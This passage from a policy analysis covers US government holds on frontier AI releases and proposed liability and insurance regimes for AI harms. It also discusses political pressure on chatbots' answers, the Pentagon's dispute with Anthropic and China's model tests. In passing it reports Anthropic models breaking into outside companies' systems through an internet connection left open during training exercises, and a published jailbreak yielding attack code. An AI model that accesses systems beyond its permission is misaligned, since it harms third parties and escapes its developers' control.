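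Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic because it disliked the company. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it designated the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why only Anthropic's models received this treatment, and Transformer wrote that the feud made it hard to tell whether the administration was concerned about safety or trying to crush the company.

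Two weeks after the letter, officials also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which counts against the simplest version of that suspicion. OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House and was discussing a gift of shares to the government around that time. Officials also let Fable 5 return after 18 days, on conditions that did not cripple it. An administration that wanted to ruin Anthropic could have kept the order in force much longer.

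But officials treated the two companies differently. OpenAI got a request and kept some control over its launch, while Anthropic got an order that shut down products already in use. A plausible innocent explanation is that Anthropic had already released its models and refused to pause, so officials could no longer stop them with a request. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. The same facts also fit an administration that was quicker to coerce a company it disliked.

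The White House is right that no law made OpenAI wait, but a developer that needs official consent to avoid an order limiting its model's release is under de facto licensing, at least for models with strong hacking abilities. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who proposed private certification, calls this an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The clearest evidence comes from two companies in June and July, so it is less certain how far the practice extends to other developers or dangers.

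Politicians in both parties disliked the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

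If Kessler's account is accurate, CAISI should have a dated, written assessment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that could settle the question of motive. If officials completed a serious assessment before 12 June, the critics' claim of retaliation becomes much weaker. It becomes much stronger if they wrote the assessment afterwards, or found the same weakness in rival models and left those on sale. Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand the file from January.

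## Making developers pay for harm

The Trump administration held back two companies' models in June, but it would rather leave most of AI safety to the courts. By October it had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The White House wanted lawsuits instead of new rules, but some experts doubted that American law covers AI agents acting on their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

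Lawsuits appeal to a government that doesn't want to run a licensing office, because victims bring the cases and judges decide them. Liability can also give a company a reason to fix dangers before release, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argued. The strength of that incentive depends on what victims have to prove, how much they can collect and whether the company has the money.

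### Negligence or strict liability

If the hypothetical developer has to pay for all the harm its model does, it will make the three-month fix, which costs $4 billion and saves $9 billion in expected damages. Both negligence and strict liability produce this result when victims can always prove their case.

| Rule | Cost of releasing now | Cost of fixing first | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
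| No liability | $0 | $4bn | Release now |
| Negligence | $10bn | $4bn | Fix first |
| Strict liability | $10bn | $5bn | Fix first |

American judges often decide negligence with a test from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. A developer that skips the fix therefore fails the test, but one that makes it owes nothing if the remaining 0.2% risk comes true. The public then bears the $1 billion of expected harm from that risk, whereas under strict liability the developer would bear it.

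The choice of rule matters more when proof is difficult. Suppose victims can show that the model caused their losses in 70% of cases, and can prove carelessness in half of those. Under strict liability, the fix reduces the developer's expected payments by $6.3 billion, which is more than the fix costs, so the developer still makes it. Under negligence, a developer that releases now expects to pay only 35% of $10 billion, or $3.5 billion. That is less than the fix costs, so the developer skips it. If victims recover less than about 44% of the harm, the developer skips the fix under strict liability too.

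Carelessness is often hard to prove because the evidence is inside the company and open to more than one interpretation. For example, Anthropic left certain exercises out of Mythos 5's training and now calls that decision a mistake. Test results at the time barely favoured the version trained with the exercises, so a jury could reasonably find the choice wrong but not careless.

The main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but receive only part of the benefit. If a model helped researchers find a cure for a disease, most of the gain would go to patients. A developer facing unlimited claims might therefore withhold a model that would do more good than harm. A negligence rule reduces this problem because a careful developer pays nothing.

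Limiting strict liability to catastrophic harm is a reasonable compromise. Weil (2024) argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that creators of frontier models should face strict liability for the harm their models cause. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, applies strict liability only to catastrophic harm. Victims of such harm would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. Negligence and product liability law would still cover other harm.

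### When a model acts on its own

An employer usually has to pay when an employee wrongfully injures someone while working. Some scholars want to apply the same rule to AI agents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employer's liability depends on the employee having broken a legal duty. An AI agent has no legal duties to break, so a court might not hold its owner liable under this rule.

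Victims can still sue over what the company's own staff did. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into would have a fairly strong negligence claim, because someone left an internet connection open by mistake. Their claim would be much weaker if staff had deliberately given the model internet access with sensible instructions and it had then done something nobody expected.

Politicians have proposed several ways to close this gap:

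- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, under civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
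- The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act's rule would suit the break-ins best. A security company whose database a model had entered would need to show only what the model did and that nobody intended it. The sponsors' November announcement had stressed civil penalties, which go to the government (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Liability to third parties would compensate victims and give them a reason to investigate.

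### When other people misuse the model

Many harms will begin with someone asking a model for help with a crime. If the law never made developers pay for such misuse, they would have little financial reason to build safeguards against criminals. Making them pay for all misuse would go too far, because they would be liable even when a fraudster had only used a chatbot to write a polite email.

Most legislators will want a rule between these extremes, in which the developer pays if it could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it with a reasonable safeguard. Under that rule, a developer would probably pay if an attacker used a published jailbreak to get its model to write working attack code. It would not pay for the fraudster's polite email, because no filter could tell that email from an ordinary one.

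Downloadable models are the hardest case because anyone can remove their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute also has a product liability bill that would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers can foresee that people will remove safeguards, so this exception would rarely protect a company that published its weights. That is probably the right result for a model with dangerous abilities, but it would be harsh on a small laboratory that published a weak one.

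When several companies may share the blame, UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes, it is hard to divide liability among developers, data suppliers, the businesses that use a model and their customers. Joint and several liability makes this easier for victims, who can collect full damages from one company and leave it to recover the others' shares. In the Anthropic break-ins, for example, a victim could claim full damages from Anthropic, which could then pursue the partner that built the exercises. The Future of Life Institute's bills would also void contracts that make a customer cover a frontier developer's liability, because a small business can't refuse such terms if every developer demands them.

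### Proving that the model caused the harm

Victims need to know that a model was involved before they can sue its developer. Anthropic didn't find a January break-in until August, and the company that suffered it could hardly have sued in the meantime. The time limit for suing should therefore start when victims discover the injury. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would give them six years from then.

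Showing that the model made a difference can be harder. Suppose a terrorist group uses a chatbot while making a biological weapon. The group might have succeeded anyway with textbooks or another company's chatbot. American courts normally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and award full damages or none.

The ordinary rule, under which a victim must show that the developer more likely than not caused the harm, can badly distort a developer's incentives. Suppose 100 companies suffer similar break-ins, and each can show a 40% chance that a particular model was responsible. The model probably caused about 40 of the break-ins, but its developer would pay for none of them. If each company could show a 60% chance, the developer would pay for all 100. Under proportional liability, the developer would pay each company 40% of its loss in the first case and 60% in the second,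 so its total bill would roughly match the harm it had caused.

In 1980, California's Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the women could not show which company had made the pills. That worked because the pills were nearly identical. The approach would suit AI poorly, since a careful developer with many customers would pay for harm caused by a careless rival's model.

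A better solution would be a law that requires developers to keep logs of what their agents do on outside systems, and lets a court presume that the model caused the harm if the logs are missing. This would not help when a criminal runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

### The law in December 2026

American victims mostly rely on state law. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois add little for them because they centre on transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, far less than the $4 billion cost of the fix. Another California law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026 and stops companies from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously. Victims still have to prove causation, and the company can still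 argue that it took ordinary care.

Courts are also starting to treat AI as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claim against Character.AI go ahead. She blamed the company's chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. The ruling is an early one and doesn't settle the question for other courts.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products by statute (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue for defective design or failure to warn, within four years. Businesses that use a model could often get out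 of a case if the developer was available and solvent. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*), which would help existing victims but couldn't change decisions that companies have already made.

The Senate negotiators' draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan identifies the negotiators as John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. A duty of care can lead to lawsuits by victims, fines from a regulator or both, and as of September the senators had not published text showing which they meant. Cruz described the work as dealing with biological and nuclear threats. If the duty covers only those, it will not help a company that a model has hacked.

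A separate draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. This duty would not cover a bystander whose computer a model attacked, because the bystander is not a user.

Under Blackburn's duty, the Federal Trade Commission would write and enforce minimum safeguards, which creates a risk of political misuse. If only victims could sue, an official who wanted a chatbot to answer differently about tariffs would have little leverage, because nobody could prove a loss from the answer. The chatbot section of Blackburn's draft does not define harm, so a regulator could claim that a misleading answer about the economy harmed users, then offer to drop the case if the company changed the answer. A clear list of harms, such as injury, property damage and financial loss,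 would make this much harder.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causation if the victim shows that it is likely. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that come from later software updates under their control.

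The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data files. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help companies like those that Anthropic's models broke into. They would have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed in 2022 to make such cases easier for victims of AI, but dropped the plan in 2025.

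| Law or proposal | Who could benefit | What the claimant must show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state negligence law | Anyone harmed | Carelessness and causation | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Individuals | A defect and causation, with some presumptions | Applies to new products after 9 December |
| AI LEAD Act | People harmed by AI products | A product liability claim, such as defective design | Introduced in September 2025 |
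| SAFE AI Act | Third parties | An unintended action by the model that harmed them | Discussion draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Undecided | Undecided, but probably a breach of the duty of care | Under negotiation |

### Caps and companies that cannot pay

Companies often ask for a liability cap, and legislators sometimes agree to protect a young industry. A cap can remove most of the incentive to prevent a disaster. The hypothetical developer's fix lowers the chance of the harm by 1.8 percentage points, so its expected saving is 1.8% of whatever the developer would have to pay, and a cap limits that amount.

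| Most the developer would pay | What the fix saves it | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| $500bn (no cap) | $9bn | Fix first |
| About $222bn | $4bn | Either |
| $20bn | $0.36bn | Release now |
| $10bn | $0.18bn | Release now |

A $20 billion liability payment would be one of the largest corporate payments in history, but a cap at that level would cover only 4% of the harm, and the company would skip the fix. The cap would have to exceed about $222 billion for the company to make the fix.

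Even without a cap on liability, a developer worth $10 billion can't pay for harm much beyond that amount. A richer company could limit what it has to pay by putting its riskiest model in a small subsidiary. In 1990 the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. Legislators can discourage this by making the parent company liable too.

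A developer worth $900 billion could in principle pay for the whole disaster. But its value depends on customers and investors who would probably leave afterward, so there might be much less left to collect. Fear of losing the company would still give its owners a reason to be careful, but the victims would need compensation from another source.

### Nuclear power's shared cap

The Price-Anderson Act has capped the liability of American nuclear plants since 1957. Congress passed it because private companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not sell enough cover. Victims' compensation comes in layers:

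1. Each plant site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess. They pay up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million.
3. Above the total, currently about $16 billion, the operators owe nothing more. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

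Victims don't have to work out which contractor made the mistake, because the cover pays out no matter who is to blame. In a serious accident, operators also give up the defence that they were not at fault. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to about $71 million in payments and legal costs, well within the private insurance available at the time. No accident has drawn on the shared layer of cover. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, or over $130 billion, though that includes dismantling the plant.

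The liability cap weakens each reactor owner's incentive to prevent the worst accidents, but the effect is probably small. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued the subsidy from the cap at about $600,000 per reactor per year, under 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. Owners also lose revenue whenever Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors shut down a reactor. A frontier developer with a $16 billion cap and no such inspectors would have far less reason to be careful.

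The shared layer gives reactor owners a reason to care about one another's safety. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. The industry's mutual property insurer has used those grades in setting premiums. The owners probably set up the institute more out of fear of a public backlash and stricter regulation than because of the bill they might face.

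Copying the nuclear industry's pool for frontier AI would be difficult because more than 90 reactors share the cost in nuclear power, while frontier AI has about five companies. Each company would have to promise more than $44 billion for the pool to exceed the $222 billion at which the fix becomes worthwhile.

### Oil spills before and after 1990

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. At the time, an 1851 law let shipowners limit their liability for many claims to the value of the ship after the accident. The owner of the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that sank off England in 1967, had cited that law to argue that it owed $50, the value of a surviving lifeboat.

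Congress responded to the Alaska spill with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act makes shipowners strictly liable for clean-up and damage, up to a cap that rises with the size of the ship. The cap does not apply if the owner was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. Owners of larger ships must prove they can pay before the ships enter American waters, and a tax on oil supports a fund for costs that nobody else covers. The act also required tankers to have double hulls, which it phased in by 2015.

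The Coast Guard recorded about 7.9 million gallons of oil spilled in US waters in 1990, 2.6 million in 1995 and 1.4 million in 2000. Spill totals vary a lot from year to year, so the exact size of the drop means little, but the amount spilled did fall.

It's much harder to say how much of the decline in spills came from liability. Large tanker spills worldwide fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about nine a year in the 1980s, before the act. They then fell to roughly eight a year in the 1990s and three in the 2000s, helped by international rules on ships and crews. The double-hull requirement was also closer to a licence condition than to a liability rule. The act is good evidence that strict liability can work alongside technical rules, but only weak evidence that it works without them.

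When shipowners were required to prove they could pay, the mutual insurers that covered most of the world's ships refused to provide the guarantees, and shipowners warned that oil deliveries would stop. New specialist companies sold the guarantees instead, and deliveries continued. Even if an AI developer can't buy insurance now, it may be able to once a law creates the demand.

For offshore wells, the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped damages at $75 million on top of clean-up costs. After the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster in 2010, BP waived the cap and eventually paid more than $65 billion in clean-up costs, compensation and penalties. A smaller company might have used the cap or gone bankrupt. A law that depends on the responsible company being rich and willing to pay is a poor model for AI.

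### Punitive damages for near misses

Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages before such a catastrophe, when a model causes a smaller harm of a kind that could easily have been much worse. The company would pay these damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss, even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

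The right amount depends on how often near misses happen compared with the disaster they warn of:

*D* = (*p* ÷ *q*) × (*H* − *K*)

Here *D* is the punitive award for one near miss, *p* is the chance of the disaster, *q* is the chance of a near miss, *H* is the disaster's cost, and *K* is the most a court could collect afterwards.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's model risked a $5 trillion disaster instead of a $500 billion one. The company is worth $900 billion, so $4.1 trillion would be uncollectable. Ordinary liability would give it reason to spend up to $16.2 billion (1.8% of $900 billion) on a fix, although the same reduction in risk would be worth $90 billion to the public. If near misses are ten times as likely as the disaster, the award for each should be $410 billion, a tenth of the uncollectable amount. The fix would also cut the chance of a near miss from 20% to 2%, saving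 the company another $73.8 billion and bringing its total savings to the full $90 billion.

The first objection is that American courts would almost certainly reduce an award that large. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, a $410 billion award would be 41,000 times the loss. The court did allow an award 526 times the loss in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in the *Exxon Valdez* case, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and in 2008 the court cut this to about $500 million, the same as the compensation. Legislators could use a civil penalty instead, although the Constitution also limits excessive fines.

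The formula also needs numbers that nobody has. Opposing expert witnesses could easily give estimates that differ tenfold, depending on whether they saw the PyPI incident, for example, as a near miss for a worldwide attack or only an embarrassing accident. Some disasters might also happen without any earlier near misses, so courts would have nothing to penalise beforehand.

A small developer would still be unable to pay the damages. If a company worth $10 billion risked a $500 billion disaster, the same formula would require $49 billion per near miss, nearly five times the company's value.

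The most worrying objection is that near-miss damages could encourage secrecy. Anthropic found and published its own break-ins, and a company facing a penalty of $410 billion would be strongly tempted not to look for them. A law could charge much less to a company that reports within days and penalise concealment, as under a licence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which companies receive immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. Near-miss damages would work best if they were modest and added to a duty to report.

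### When insurers reduce risk

A law could instead require every developer to insure itself against the harm it might do. Insurance guarantees victims some compensation, but it can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard, and it usually grows with the amount of cover.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research. Insurers can make a client safer in several ways:

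- leaving it to pay part of any loss
- charging it more if it is riskier than others
- monitoring it, and refusing cover unless it follows safety rules
- refusing claims when it has broken those rules
- paying for safety research or lobbying for stricter laws.

Some insurers do these things well. Others underprice their policies to win customers, fail to coordinate with one another, or encourage clients to comply only on paper and hide information. An insurer that sets a price without checking anything gives a developer no extra reason to be careful, and may reduce the reason it had.

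Trout argues that insurers can add the most where other incentives are weakest. A company already has a reason to avoid injuring its customers, because they will leave, but it may lose few sales if an accident hurts other people. Competition, overconfident founders and the hope of a government rescue can all make it more careless. Trout therefore expects insurance to be especially effective for rare catastrophes that harm people other than customers, which are the main danger from frontier AI.

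Insurance could also solve the problem of the $10 billion developer. If the developer had to insure against the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be about $10 billion with the defect and $1 billion after the fix. It could not afford to release the model unfixed, so the insurer would in effect control the release, as a licensing agency would.

No insurer could sell that policy today. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, hold roughly $750 billion of capital, and they would not risk most of it on one AI company. A $20 billion policy might be possible, but the $4 billion fix would cut its fair premium by only $0.36 billion, so the insurer would have no reason to insist on the fix. It might still insist on cheap safeguards, such as isolating test machines from the internet, which could have prevented the Anthropic break-ins.

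For this reason, Trout opposes a broad insurance requirement with low limits and prefers a narrow one with high limits. It would cover only catastrophes and encourage a few major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. It would ban pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because they leave the risk with that company. Trout also thinks insurance works best when the law makes one company liable regardless of fault, as nuclear law roughly does.

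Suppose five developers each promised $50 billion to such a mutual. With $250 billion at stake, the fix would save the group $4.5 billion, slightly more than its cost. The other four members would have good reason to demand the fix and enough technical knowledge to check that it worked.

The other members of a mutual insurer would also be the developer's competitors. If its release were delayed by three months, they would gain some of its customers at no cost to themselves, so they might demand fixes that weren't worth making. A mutual would therefore need independent inspectors and a quick appeal to someone outside the industry. It would also have to set premiums with little history to go on, because no AI model has yet caused a loss anywhere near the size the mutual would cover.

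## Preventing political control of what models say

An insurer can make a developer fix a dangerous model, but it has no reason to care what the model says about tariffs. Officials do care, because voters now ask chatbots political questions. Officials might also want to control what a model does, for example by making it stop helping the other party's campaign staff or help with surveillance that its developer had ruled out.

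### Telling a safety rule from a political one

Governments have good reasons to regulate some of what AI models say. Few people object to a ban on explaining how to make nerve gas, and California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

Other rules divide people along party lines. A 2024 Colorado law aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating when they help decide who gets a job or a loan. Its supporters saw it as ordinary civil-rights law, but President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws claimed it might force models to give false results. Each side thinks the other is politicising the technology, and no definition of political control will settle that argument.

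Two tests separate legitimate demands from political ones in most cases: whether the official would make the same demand if the answer embarrassed the other party, and whether an expert who dislikes the official could confirm the harm. A demand to remove nerve-gas instructions easily passes both. The demand that the hypothetical developer's model change its answer about tariffs probably fails the first.

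An official's complaint about what a chatbot says on tariffs is a harder case than it looks, because economists can check whether tariffs have raised prices, and a model could easily get this wrong. An official who thinks a chatbot is wrong can say so in public, like any other critic. The danger comes when the same official is also deciding whether the company's next model can go on sale.

### How small a threat is enough

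Suppose that changing the tariff answer would cost the developer $10 million in staff time and lost goodwill. The company gains by giving in whenever

chance that the official carries out the threat × loss if it happens > $10 million.

| Lever | What an official could threaten | Company's loss | Chance at which giving in pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden share or licence | A three-month hold on the release | $4bn | 0.25% |
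| Risk-rated compute tax | The higher rating | $9bn | 0.11% |
| Flat 10% compute tax | Refusing an exemption for safety monitoring | $60m | 17% |
| Liability | A $50 million lawsuit by a state | $50m | 20% |

A licensing official therefore doesn't need to be very convincing. The company would give in if it saw a one in 400 chance that refusing would delay it by three months.

The table doesn't apply to a half stake with voting rights, because the government could then threaten the managers' jobs. The managers may change the model's answers to protect themselves, even if the change is bad for the company.

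Officials can use a tax to put political pressure on AI companies only where they have discretion over it. In April 2025 Trump suggested that Harvard should lose its tax exemption, a day after the university rejected his administration's demands about its hiring, admissions and teaching. Since 1998 federal law has partly guarded against such pressure by barring the president and White House staff from asking the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. A compute tax should have the same rule for ratings and exemptions.

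Liability is slower and spreads the power among many people, but some of them hold elected office. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to ask why their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might break the state's law against deceiving consumers. A company that changed its answers to please Missouri might then face a complaint from California, so pressure from different states can partly cancel out.

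Private lawsuits can also have political effects. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI. He had a real complaint, and no official was involved, but the settlement went well beyond correcting the falsehood. Juries could produce similar results if the law let them award damages for vague harms.

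### The order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", meaning they answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time must pay for its model's removal.

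The order is more restrained than its title suggests. A government can choose what it buys, and the order states that Washington should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A vendor can meet the neutrality condition through disclosure, such as by publishing its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. The order also responds to a real fault in one company's image generator, which had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

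But the only dogma the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Scholars study and dispute both, so a vendor can't tell whether a fair summary of the research would count as truth-seeking or as a breach. Trump spoke more bluntly at the signing, saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

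In December 2025, Vought (2025) instructed agencies on carrying out the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Vendors would have to measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules, according to Digital Policy Alert. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on applying the two principles to its own purchases.

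The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause for AI. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) described a March version that combined the neutrality principles with a right to use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose". By June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the agency had dropped that right and added a requirement to give vendors written notice and time to correct a fault before it could end a contract for cause.

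A government purchasing rule can also affect what other customers' chatbots say, because a company may find it cheaper to change one model than to maintain two. Still, an American company can turn down the government's business and sell the same model to everyone else, so AP's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) goes too far in comparing the order to China's state-driven approach.

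### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the consequences.

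On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, under a law that Congress passed to protect military computers from sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude on those terms. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. The official justification, a four-page memo, was dated three days after both announcements. Its author, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive on 4 March about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote "we are very close here".

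The case doesn't quite fit the definition of politicisation, since nobody asked for Claude to give different answers. A customer can also reject a product whose terms it dislikes, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. But the penalty went much further than that, and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The case is also worrying for anyone who wants public control to make AI safer, because the government was trying to remove a safeguard.

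On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. She found that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and that the penalties came a day after the company criticised the government's position. Government lawyers had argued that the government would have assessed the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused privately.

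Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a second law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Anthropic had to challenge that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In Judge Gregory Katsas's view, the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

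Lin had found that Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the Pentagon installed it. That doesn't fully answer Katsas, who also worried about what the company might do before delivery. But his concern would apply to any developer. At the hearing in May, another judge in the majority, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other such models.

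For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's dealings with civilian agencies and its unrelated business with contractors. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision left companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

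Hegseth used the government's power as a customer, which is not one of the four levers and would still exist if Congress rejected every AI bill now before it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue. Other developers could see that a public refusal might cost them revenue too.

### China's test questions

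In China, a developer can't sell to the public without accepting the government's terms. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The rules require the content to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid anything that incites people to subvert state power.

A technical standard published in 2024 explains how to test for this. It lists 31 risks and asks for several sets of questions:

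- a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all the risks, from which reviewers check at least 1,000 answers and must find 90% acceptable
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse 95%
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5%.

The last requirement stops a company from passing by making its model refuse all sensitive questions. The questions a model must answer include some about China's political system and history, so it needs acceptable answers to them. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials also test models with their own questions, including some about President Xi Jinping. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

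Most of the 31 risks would be familiar to an American regulator, including discrimination, invasion of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The group that covers subversion also covers terrorism and pornography. A company can't skip the political tests, because the same office runs them alongside the ordinary safety tests and gives one decision. An American licence with a broad standard, such as serving the public interest, would let officials combine safety and political tests in the same way, even without a list of forbidden topics.

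### What happened in broadcasting

The United States has regulated broadcasting under a broad "public interest" standard for about a century. A television station needs a federal licence, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve the licence's transfer when a company sells the station. The law forbids the commission to censor programmes but requires it to decide whether a transfer serves the public interest.

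In 2024 Trump sued CBS over its editing of an interview with his election opponent, Kamala Harris. Many lawyers thought the case was weak. CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval for an $8 billion merger with Skydance, and in July 2025 it paid $16 million to settle. About three weeks later, after Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias, the commission approved the merger by two votes to one. Nobody has proved that the approval depended on the settlement.

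In a more open case in September 2025, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to what the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel had said about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr told a podcast. Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC stations and wanted approval for a $6.2 billion merger, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme. ABC then suspended it, but brought Kimmel back within a week after a public outcry that included criticism from the Republican senator Ted Cruz. The commission had issued no order, so there was nothing for a court to review.

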